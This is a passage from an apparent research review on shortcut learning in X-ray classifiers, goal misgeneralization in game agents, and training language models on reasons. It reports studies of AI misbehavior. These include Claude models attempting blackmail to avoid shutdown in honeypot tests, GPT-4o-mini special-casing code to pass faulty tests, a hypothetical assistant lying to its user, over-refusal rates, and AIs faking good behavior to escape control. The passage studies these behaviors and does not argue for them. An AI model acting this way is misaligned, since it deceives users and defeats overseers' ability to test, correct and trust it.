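DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so a network could use any difference between the sources to tell positives from negatives. DeGrave and colleagues recreated this setup with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative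 images from NIH. Their networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, each image's predicted odds of COVID-19 moved toward those of the image its new marker came from. The change was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an image raised the odds, because the two sources of images positioned patients differently. These edits test directly whether the output depends on a feature, which a saliency map does not.

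Testing in another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. The Spanish images had the same difference in positioning, so a network that relied on it would have kept some of its accuracy there. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

Experts can also help earlier, when the data are collected. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes tests for particular shortcuts in four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. Sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in the collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcuts as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable imaging models that a review found one year into the pandemic.

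Some shortcuts harm particular groups of patients. Networks can infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that use such information treat groups unfairly, both on familiar data and at new hospitals. Correcting for the shortcuts made models fairer on familiar data, but not reliably at new hospitals. The models that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest there. This supports premise 2 for one kind of evidence that people reject, though the measure is fairness rather than overall accuracy.

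Newer systems have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examined a model that can look for many diseases without separate training for each. Across five collections of chest X-rays from several countries, the model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. These gaps were larger than those of radiologists, and the model encoded more demographic information than radiologists could infer from the images.

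### Average accuracy and the worst case

Features that experts would exclude helped in Nastl and Hardt's tables but hurt in the X-rays. One difference is why each feature is correlated with the outcome. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that even a correlation that arises from a common cause can last if it comes from natural processes that work the same way everywhere. High blood pressure accompanies diabetes in every state because of how the body works, but a particular style of X-ray marker accompanies pneumonia only while the hospital that uses it has unusually many pneumonia patients.

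The shifts also differ in size. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, as in the earlier worked example, causal features did best only after a strong shift. They also suggest why using all the features works better under mild shifts. If two states have the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in both, then the best possible classifier for one state is also the best for the other, and more features make it easier to approximate. But learning to recognize Mount Sinai doesn't help a network in Indiana, where no patient comes from Mount Sinai.

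These results favor using experts to exclude evidence rather than to select it. Any radiologist can see that the lettering on a marker isn't a sign of disease, but nobody can list every useful clue to diabetes. The explanation penalty works by exclusion, so Nastl and Hardt's findings count less against it than against a rule of using only known causes. But people can exclude only what they notice. A network in the pneumonia study distinguished images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its inpatient wards every time. The researchers didn't notice that the emergency department stored its images with inverted colors until they inspected them by hand.

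Using all features won in each of Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks, so it would also win if judged by the worst task alone. But each score is an average over everyone in the new setting, which can hide a group for whom the model fails. The 16 tasks also can't represent every change a model will encounter in use.

Zech and colleagues give an example of how a good average can hide a dangerous failure. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung show a chest tube because doctors have already begun treatment, and a network may learn to detect the tube. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung have a tube. A network that detects only tubes finds 900 cases. One that detects the collapse itself 80% of the time finds 800, including 80 of the 100 untreated patients. The tube detector has the better average, and would at any hospital with similar treatment practices, but it misses every patient who still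 needs a diagnosis. It would find no cases in an emergency department where no patient has a tube yet.

*The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a 2026 review, notes that most studies report only overall performance, which can conceal differences between groups. Good worst-case performance is not enough by itself. A model that predicts survival for every hospital patient performs almost the same in every setting, but it can't identify patients in danger.

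Which measure matters more for safety depends on how much harm the errors can do. If a program decides whom to invite for a free diabetes check, scattered mistakes do limited harm, and average accuracy is a reasonable guide. If many hospitals rely on the same program to rule out collapsed lungs, one type of case that it consistently misses can harm patients at all of them, and good results on other patients don't make up for it. Developers of the second program need to know how well it works for the group it serves worst and in places where a suspected shortcut is absent. Nastl and Hardt instead compared their feature sets by overall accuracy and by a version that gives each outcome equal weight, so expert-chosen features might still protect against rare, severe failures that their experiment could not detect.

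## Agents that pursue the wrong goal, and what classifiers can show about them

According to premise 4, the lessons of the classifier experiments also apply to agents. The main evidence against this premise is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal.

### A moved coin and too many keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels with different layouts but with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. Then they put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally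 ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment and counted how often the agent got the coin. On 50,000 test levels, the trained agent got it 59.1% of the time. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got it 55.5% of the time, so the agent probably collected most of its coins just because they were in its way.

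The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout training, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin, but the agent learned a different goal that earned the same reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment as an example and distinguishes such failures from goal misspecification, in which developers give a model an imperfect substitute for the goal they have in mind.

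Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more often if the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and that more randomization helped further. The agent had learned to handle new obstacles from the 100,000 layouts, but it could not learn to seek the coin from them because the coin was always at the end of the level.

In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese was instead placed at random within a region around the corner during training, agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. The classifiers that Nagarajan and colleagues trained also used shortcuts that were only partly reliable.

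In another version of the maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if people wanted lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in training indicated which they wanted.

In the third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying.

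This example is the most relevant to premise 4. The agent recognized keys and chests and knew how to use them, apart from its mistake about the pictures. Its main error was in how much it valued keys, so it would have passed an inspection of its evidence.

It can be difficult to find out which goal an agent has learned, even with access to its internals. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its actions, and a critic, which estimated how much reward to expect and guided the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Someone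 who had inspected only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

Langosco and colleagues designed their environments to produce these failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order, and it learned to follow the partner. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and was penalized repeatedly. Its past rewards were among its inputs, so it had the information to notice the problem.

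### Training on the levels that matter

Adding a few exceptions to the training data does not always work as well as it did in CoinRun. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and a substitute goal call for different behavior in only 1% of the training levels. An agent that pursues the substitute everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible score, the agent may still have the wrong goal.

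Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a general version of this result and studied a remedy. Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of levels. The alternative is to choose the policy π, the agent's rule for choosing actions, that solves:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Here Λ is a mix of levels, and G is the agent's regret on that mix, which is how far its score falls short of the best possible score. In effect, an adversary picks the levels on which the agent has the most left to gain. If a mouse ignores cheese that isn't in the corner, the adversary keeps putting the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for it.

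The theorem for this method guarantees that a policy within ε of the minimax solution is also within ε of the best possible score on any later mix of levels. It resembles the theorem about causal predictors, but it protects against wrong goals as well as wrong evidence. It assumes that the agent can train on the levels where the two goals lead to different behavior and that the reward is correct on those levels, but developers don't have to know in advance which levels they are.

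Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method in three simple grid games. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels separated it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. The regret-based methods usually needed fewer such levels, because their adversaries found and repeated them. The most flexible adversary could also edit levels. When given the true best score for each level, it prevented the failure in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

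Real adversaries have to estimate the best possible score, and these experiments used the highest score the agent had ever achieved on the level. In the keys-and-chests game, this estimate was often too low, because an agent was unlikely to score well by chance on levels with few chests. The flexible adversary then did worse than ordinary training.

Other researchers are trying to predict which goal an agent will learn. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, a 2026 work on readable decision trees, describes an agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. Neither the goal nor the lava moved during training. People could read the agent's policy and see that it had not learned the general task, and tests with other layouts confirmed this. However, the agent got stuck in those layouts, so by Shah and colleagues' definition it had lost its competence rather than pursued another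 goal.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mainly examines whether developers who know how they trained an agent can predict what it will do in an unfamiliar environment. The study covers more than 100 training procedures and tests the agents from each in more than 250 new environments. It focuses on agents trained in several stages, which may each reward something different, because researchers know little about how such stages combine.

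### When the evidence is at fault

Other agents fail because, like the X-ray classifiers, they rely on the wrong evidence. This is common in imitation learning, where a network learns to predict what an expert did from what the expert could observe. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from video showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the light without learning to watch for pedestrians, but when the network is driving, the light stays off until it brakes. A network trained on video without the dashboard drives better because it has to predict braking from the road.

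This failure, called causal confusion, occurs when a network bases its actions on something that accompanies the expert's actions but doesn't cause them. De Haan and colleagues induced it in several video games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. Networks shown this information either needed many more demonstrations to play well or never did. In Pong, such a network predicted the expert's moves better than a network without the information, but played worse.

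Other researchers had seen the same thing in an earlier driving experiment, whose results de Haan and colleagues reproduce. Two networks learned to drive in a realistic simulator, and only one received the car's recent path. Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts the expert's actions, so lower is better.

| Network | Perplexity on held-out driving | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
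|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

A network can predict a driver's actions accurately and still drive badly. Suppose a driver repeats the previous action in 95 of every 100 video frames. A network that always copies the previous action would predict the driver with 95% accuracy. But once the network is driving, the previous action is its own, so it never changes what it is doing.

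De Haan and colleagues address this by testing which inputs matter. With n inputs, any of 2ⁿ sets could be the causes, so they train a single network to handle all of them. During training on the demonstrations, they hide a random set of inputs each time and tell the network which ones are hidden. Then they let it act with different sets hidden and use its scores to estimate which inputs help. If an expert is available, they can instead ask what the expert would do in the situations where the network's actions depend most on which inputs are hidden.

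Researchers disagree about how to explain these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier work attributed them to the shift that arises when an agent's actions feed back into its inputs, rather than to causal confusion. Under either explanation, the problem remains unsolved. Apart from repeatedly consulting an expert while the agent acts, which is laborious, each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another case.

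### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a similar problem in agents that learned from reward to play Pong, a game in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. They built agents that make decisions in steps people can follow. These agents first list the objects on the screen with their positions, then compute relations between them, such as distances. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree.

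The tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle mainly by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the two had a correlation of 0.996. Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of their own agent and of standard deep networks fell to the level of random play.

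Saliency maps had not revealed the problem. For the standard networks, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the networks were playing for sensible reasons. The maps showed which objects affected the output but not how.

The researchers corrected their agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The agent then played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden. People rejected a piece of the agent's evidence, the agent stopped using it, and its behavior generalized better, as we would expect if supervising reasons improves generalization. Agents rewarded for keeping their paddle level with the ball also did not rely on the opponent.

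Removing the opponent worked so cleanly partly because the agent received a list of objects from a nearly perfect detector that read the game's memory. Once the opponent was off that list, the agent had no other information about it. An agent that learns from raw images has no object list from which to remove the opponent.

Agents have the same problem in games other than Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the games they had learned. People cope well with such changes, but the agents' scores fell sharply across several training methods and network designs.

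Delfosse and colleagues also encountered a problem that removing evidence did not solve. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her child from monkeys, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learned to stay there and punch. To get them to complete the level, the researchers added a reward for moving toward the child. Unlike in CoinRun, the fault was in the reward, but agents in both games needed a different goal, which removing evidence would not have given them.

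### Where agents differ from classifiers

An agent's actions help determine its later inputs, whereas a classifier's mistake on one X-ray doesn't affect the next X-ray it receives. In the driving and Pong examples of de Haan and colleagues, this feedback turned a small flaw in prediction into a large flaw in control. An agent can also create unfamiliar situations by succeeding. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, which it could destroy by picking up shields. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, which left less time for apples. Training on games of 100 steps solved the problem, because they included periods without monsters.

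In this example, a test on new 25-step games would have found nothing wrong. Developers of classifiers can often describe a shift by comparing two hospitals or two states, while developers of agents also have to consider what situations the agent's own behavior will lead to.

Agents can also fail while acting competently. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did little harm to its score. With the misleading partner, it navigated expertly but scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable agent risks causing harm only by accident.

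Classifiers can also do worse than chance, as one of Viviano and colleagues' pneumonia classifiers did. But a classifier's error ends with the label, while an agent can build on its error for as long as it runs. In these examples, using the wrong evidence also looked different from pursuing the wrong goal. Anyone watching the Pong agent with the wrong evidence would notice that it could no longer play, but the CoinRun agent with the wrong goal looked like a good player who kept missing coins.

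A deeper problem for the premise is that correct beliefs can serve a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book restaurant tables for a user named Alice. During the pandemic it knows that Alice would prefer a video call, but its goal is still to arrange meetings in restaurants. Its accurate knowledge of her wishes helps it choose an effective lie, and it tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease.

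*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a formal proof that training can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal. Let U be the intended goal and Ũ another goal. Suppose that the same policies are best for both goals in every training situation, but that in some other situation every policy that is best for Ũ is very bad for U. An agent that has a correct model of the world and pursues Ũ well everywhere behaves in training exactly as an agent with the goal U might, so training could produce it. In the other situation, it competently does the wrong thing. The proof assumes that training may produce any capable agent that does well in the training situations, so it shows that the failure is possible, but not how likely it is.

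If an agent has the wrong goal, some standard ways of improving generalization could backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent that plans with a better model of its surroundings makes fewer mistakes from incompetence, but also pursues the wrong goal more effectively. Richens and Everitt's theorems on robust agents don't address whether the goal is right, since they take it as given.

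The game experiments provide only partial evidence that agents have correct beliefs and wrong goals. The critic in CoinRun gave the coin no weight, but this could be because the network detected the coin and didn't value it, or because it never learned to detect it. The sphere agent received its past rewards as input, but may have learned to ignore them. The keys-and-chests agent is a clearer example, because it had to recognize both objects to play as it did.

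An agent that pursues a goal hard also tends to find the errors in the signal that measures its performance. In a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues wanted their agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they rewarded it for its position relative to the next pair. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. It reached human-level scores only after they added a reward for speed. In work by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an adversary picked levels by searching for high estimated regret. Where the estimates were biased, an adversary with more freedom to search was misled further. A classifier makes errors on the inputs it receives, but it doesn't search for inputs on which it is wrong.

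Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who helped write Claude's constitution, considers how closely an AI's motives must match ours in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He accepts that an AI that pursues slightly wrong long-term goals to an extreme could produce a world with almost nothing of value in it. But he thinks an AI can be safe if it follows instructions and refuses to seize power when it has the chance, even if its motives for refusing don't exactly match human ones. Similarly, image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough to use even on unfamiliar pictures.

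The comparison is reasonable for an agent that only has to rule out certain actions, but less so for one that also has strong long-term goals. Carlsmith acknowledges that such an agent might look for the nearest plan that its scruples don't exclude. CoinRun is also a reason for caution about the less demanding standard, because its agent missed the coin without pursuing its goal to an extreme.

### Goals as learned features

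Someone who accepts premise 4 could reply that an agent also learns its goal from evidence. The critic in CoinRun takes an image and produces a number, as a classifier does, and it learned to base that number on the end of the level instead of the coin. On this view, the agent learned a shortcut for predicting where reward comes from. Langosco and colleagues make the same connection when they say that their environments underspecified the link between situations and reward.

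Systems that learn a reward from people's choices provide direct evidence for this. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which people compared pairs of robot movements and a network learned to predict which they preferred. In all three robot tasks, the network treated features that merely accompanied good behavior as if they made it good, even after training on many comparisons. An agent trained on the network's scores would then pursue those accompanying features as goals.

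If goals are learned features, remedies for shortcuts might work on them. Armstrong and colleagues tried one developed for classifiers, which involves training several models that fit the same data using different features and then choosing between them. Their agent first learned from ordinary CoinRun levels. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and formed two hypotheses about what the reward was for. One amounted to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person looked at a picture representing each hypothesis and picked the correct one. The agent then trained on the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

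This agent got the coin in 71.7% of the test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. A version that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, without asking anyone, got it in 65.4%, so the human answer accounts for about half of the improvement. Answering took little effort, since the person only had to choose between two pictures.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that people can supervise a goal much as they supervise evidence. But it comes from one game and an algorithm that its developers have not made public. The agent also had access to levels of the new kind before the test, and some of the gain may come from that extra practice, which the standard agent did not have.

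Several lessons from classifiers carry over to agents. An agent's training is underspecified because it can fit many goals, just as a classifier's can fit many rules. Agents also learn shortcuts, as the brake light and the opponent's paddle show, and methods for correcting shortcuts carry over too. *GABRIL* (2025) describes a method that records where people look as they perform a task and trains an imitating agent to attend to the same places. The method resembles the explanation penalty that Ross and colleagues proposed for classifiers, but people don't have to mark anything by hand.

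Varied training data also help both, provided that the variation separates the right rule from the wrong one. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, and a thousand more demonstrations with the same arrangement would not correct this. For an agent used in the wider world, developers would have to guess which of the many things that stayed fixed in training might change. Shah and colleagues give the absence of a pandemic or a major war as examples.

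In classification, people specify the output they want for each training example, and the main uncertainty is which evidence the model uses to produce it. An agent can use the right evidence and still value the wrong outcome, so getting a classifier to use the right evidence does not show how to give an agent the right goal. Marking keys and chests as relevant would not have changed the agent that hoarded keys, since it already relied on both.

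The closest parallel in classifiers is the model that used the right cause but predicted its effect wrongly outside the training range. The reply is therefore right that goals are learned and that people can sometimes correct them, but correcting them requires supervising what the agent treats as worth achieving as well as the evidence it uses.

### Generalization with and without an adversary

All these remedies rely on an agent's behavior in tests being representative of its behavior elsewhere, which might not be true of a capable agent that understood its training. Shah and colleagues compare two imaginary AI systems, both knowledgeable and intelligent. One does what its designers intended. The other has a different goal, but knows that its designers may shut it down if it behaves badly. Both would behave identically in training, and both could give reasons people approve of if asked.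 None of the agents in the game experiments could hide a goal this way, because a network that plays CoinRun has no concept of designers or tests.

In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith separates the two situations. The central problem there is that developers can test an AI only on safe inputs, where it has no opportunity to do catastrophic harm, but need it to behave well on dangerous ones too, the first time it meets them. Carlsmith divides the work into four steps:

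1. Get the AI to follow instructions reliably on safe inputs.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking this good behavior to mislead its developers.
3. Make sure that an AI that isn't faking will also follow instructions on dangerous inputs.
4. Give it instructions that rule out harmful behavior.

Carlsmith calls the third step the "science of non-adversarial generalization" and considers it much easier once the second has succeeded. Suppose developers have trained an AI not to press a button that gives it more computing power, even though pressing it would help with most of its tasks. They want to know whether it will press the button when it first talks to a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can keep fans of several other teams out of training too, then check whether the AI leaves the button alone when it meets them. If it does, and if it isn't trying to mislead anyone,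 there is little reason to expect a different result with Dolphins fans.

The research on classifiers and the failures in CoinRun, Pong and the driving simulator all concern the third step. The failures show that this step isn't trivial, but they also support Carlsmith's optimism about it, since a few levels with a moved coin or an invisible opponent were enough to expose the problem. Choosing the right thing to vary is harder. Carlsmith concedes that the move from safe to dangerous inputs may differ in important ways from any change that developers can study safely. If the AI's abilities increased at the same time, its behavior would be even harder to predict, so Carlsmith recommends keeping the two changes separate.

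Experiments on classifiers provide almost no evidence about the second step, which Carlsmith considers the hardest of the four. An X-ray network that relies on a metal token does so whether or not anyone is checking, but an AI that wants to pass its tests could leave the button alone with every group of fans its developers try, and press it only when the extra power would let it escape their control. Varied data and held-out tests would then make the developers more confident without making the AI safer.

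Shah and colleagues suggest looking inside the model and selecting for good outputs produced "for good reasons", but add that this could produce a model that also deceives the tools used to inspect it. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes training an AI against a method of detecting bad motives from using the method only to check the result. Both put some pressure on the AI to hide its motives, but training does so much faster. This is a particular problem for supervising reasons, because that method trains on them. The text classifier whose top-layer attention Ferreira and colleagues trained showed a harmless version of the problem. Developers who train an agent on its reasons therefore need a separate way to examine them, one not used in the training.

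## Language models trained on reasons as well as actions

Developers can supervise a language model's reasons by writing them into its training text. They can add an explanation to the model's answer, edit the reasoning it writes before answering, or change the purpose the user gives for a task. Researchers test whether the reasons matter by trying to vary them while keeping the actions the same.

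A person's choice between two answers can have several reasons, so premise 1 applies here too. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a model "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply says that the model doesn't speak that language and asks for English. The other asks what the two strange words mean. An annotator preferred the second reply, which is also longer and more detailed, so a model trained on this choice could learn to write longer replies. But the annotator objected to the first reply because it seemed dismissive.

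The researchers turned explanations like this one into a list of principles for training a model, and added general values that people had described in a survey. They compared this list with one inferred from people's choices alone. Survey participants preferred the list based on reasons and values, but models trained on the two lists scored about the same on benchmarks of reasoning and bias. Those benchmarks don't give a model opportunities to do serious harm, and other researchers have found larger effects in tests that include such opportunities.

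### Refusals with and without ethical reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues started from a failure of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes tried to blackmail an employee in a fictional scenario. In that scenario, the model reads a company's email and learns that the employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Two other scenarios gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave.

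To correct the failure, the researchers generated scenarios similar in structure to the tests, in which the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that did not take the unethical option, totaling about 30 million tokens (words or parts of words). The average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation begins. The most effective instructions were to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and object to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. They again kept only responses that avoided the unethical option, and removed the extra instructions before training. This time the rate fell to about 3%. The results were similar when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly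 8,000 examples in each collection, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

Responses generated with the extra instructions contained more ethical reasoning. In one, the model considered changing some performance data and reasoned that this would falsify records. In a response generated without them, the model gave more attention to an urgent repair, a competing system's safety record and an upcoming test against that system. It also rejected sabotage, but reasoned less about its obligations.

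However, the instructions may have changed the model's actions as well as its reasons. In the example about performance data, the model also planned to finish its assigned work, document the problem and object through proper channels. The experiment ensured only that the model never took the unethical option, so what it did instead could vary. A stricter test would pair different explanations with exactly the same actions.

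### Advice that carried over to actions

Training on near-copies of a test can improve a model's score without changing much else. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also trained the model on conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight.

Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehavior to about 1%, as did 85 million tokens of near-copies with ethical reasoning. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior. It could not have achieved this by copying actions from similar scenarios, because it only gave advice in training, while the honeypots required it to act. Something in the advice carried over to the model's own choices, plausibly the ethical reasoning.

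The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude drafted each response with instructions to follow its constitution, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant section. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, close to the original 22%. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the user's question, raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but the rewriting could have improved the recommendations as well as the explanations. Researchers could separate the two effects by pairing each final recommendation with the explanation from the first draft. The rate would stay near 1% if the better recommendations were responsible and rise toward 19% if the explanations were.

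### Refusals, reasons or both

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) ran a simpler experiment that varied the reasons more precisely. They took 256 examples of a model declining a harmful request and split each response into a refusal statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and the reasons for it. They then trained small models on the statements, the reasons or both, together with the same 1,024 ordinary examples.

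Models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse harmless ones that sound similar. For example, a model trained on statements and reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained only on reasons gave instructions. The table shows how often two of the models answered such harmless requests. It also shows their average scores on four harder tests of resistance to harmful requests, where lower scores are better.

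| Training responses | Llama: harmless requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests answered | Llama: harmful-request score | Mistral: harmful-request score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 48% | 56% | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Statement and reasons | 39% | 49% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Reasons only | 71% | 75% | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Models trained on a refusal statement with reasons were more resistant to harmful requests than models trained on the statement alone, but they also refused more harmless requests. Training on the reasons without the statement corrected this over-refusal and kept the added resistance. The training responses declined the request in all three cases, so the same basic behavior generalized differently depending on how the response justified it.

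The position of the refusal also mattered: the Llama model answered 60% of the harmless requests when the refusal came at the end of the response, compared with 39% when it came at the beginning. A model that starts with a standard apology refuses before it writes any reasons, so the reasons can't affect the decision. Kim and Kim conclude that the apology leads models to rely on superficial cues, such as the words "blow up".

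Specific reasons also worked better than general ones. The Llama model answered 80% of the harmless requests after training on reasons that specified the harmful act, such as counterfeiting money, compared with 66% after training on reasons that mentioned only "this kind of behavior". This supports the case for supervising reasons, since a specific reason identifies which part of the request made it harmful. But the models were small, and they improved at telling requests apart, which is closer to classification than to acting well under temptation.

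### Honest answers reached by thinking about cheating

If good reasons improve behavior, bad reasons should make it worse even when the resulting action is right. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), the forum users ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout tested this with programming problems. TurnTrout is Alex Turner, whose earlier essay argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

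The researchers showed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each problem along with the tests that its code was supposed to pass. One test for each problem was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. To pass them all, the model had to cheat by writing code that treated one input as a special case. The experiment had three steps:

1. Generate solutions under an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. The model cheated 28% of the time.
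2. Discard every solution that cheated. This left 146 honest examples.
3. Remove the instruction and train the model on the honest examples.

After this training, the model cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind, although all the solutions it was trained on were honest. The cause was probably the reasoning that preceded those solutions. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. The reasoning identified the mistake and raised the possibility of adding a condition to get around it, but the program that followed was correct. The reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the examples and included an intention to pass them in 32%.

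The researchers also trained a copy on honest solutions with the instruction left in place, and that copy cheated less than before. The reasoning in its training examples was no better, but the instruction explained why the model was thinking about the tests. Without the instruction, the examples taught the model to think about the tests unprompted. The comparison therefore varied the context of the reasoning rather than its quality.

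Among other OpenAI models, training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions without the instruction increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often. A model that cheats often may learn more from honest code than from thoughts about tests. But all the models cheated more after this training than after training with the instruction in place.

These results also make it less likely that subliminal learning explains the whole effect. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs through patterns unrelated to the outputs' apparent meaning. This works best when the two models have the same origin. Since the effect also appeared in other models, the meaning of the text probably played a part. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may have added to it there.

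The most important missing control is training on the code alone. If cheating still increased, the reasoning could not be the main cause. One commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* predicted that most of the effect would disappear without the reasoning, and also suggested rewriting the reasoning while keeping the code. The researcher who ran the experiment agreed that both tests would be valuable.

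Another commenter pointed out that training on written reasoning clearly makes a model more likely to write such reasoning again, but it's less clear that it strengthens the internal computation that originally produced the text. The model may learn an easier way to produce the same words. The experiment mainly supports the claim about written reasoning, while Turner's essay and premise 3 concern the internal computation. Whether the written reasons cause the model's actions is a separate question.

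Kutasov and colleagues used nearly the same procedure with the opposite aim. They generated responses under instructions to be ethical, kept only those with an acceptable outcome, and removed the instructions before training. Together, the experiments suggest that training on a response can pass on the attitude behind it, good or bad, even when the final action doesn't show it. A weakness of both is that the instructions could have affected details of the responses other than the reasons.

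*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method in which developers generate responses under instructions that discourage misbehavior, then train the model on those responses as though the instructions had permitted misbehavior. This prevented models from learning to special-case code to pass tests, overwrite the functions that evaluate their work, or flatter users, even though the training signal mistakenly rewarded these behaviors.

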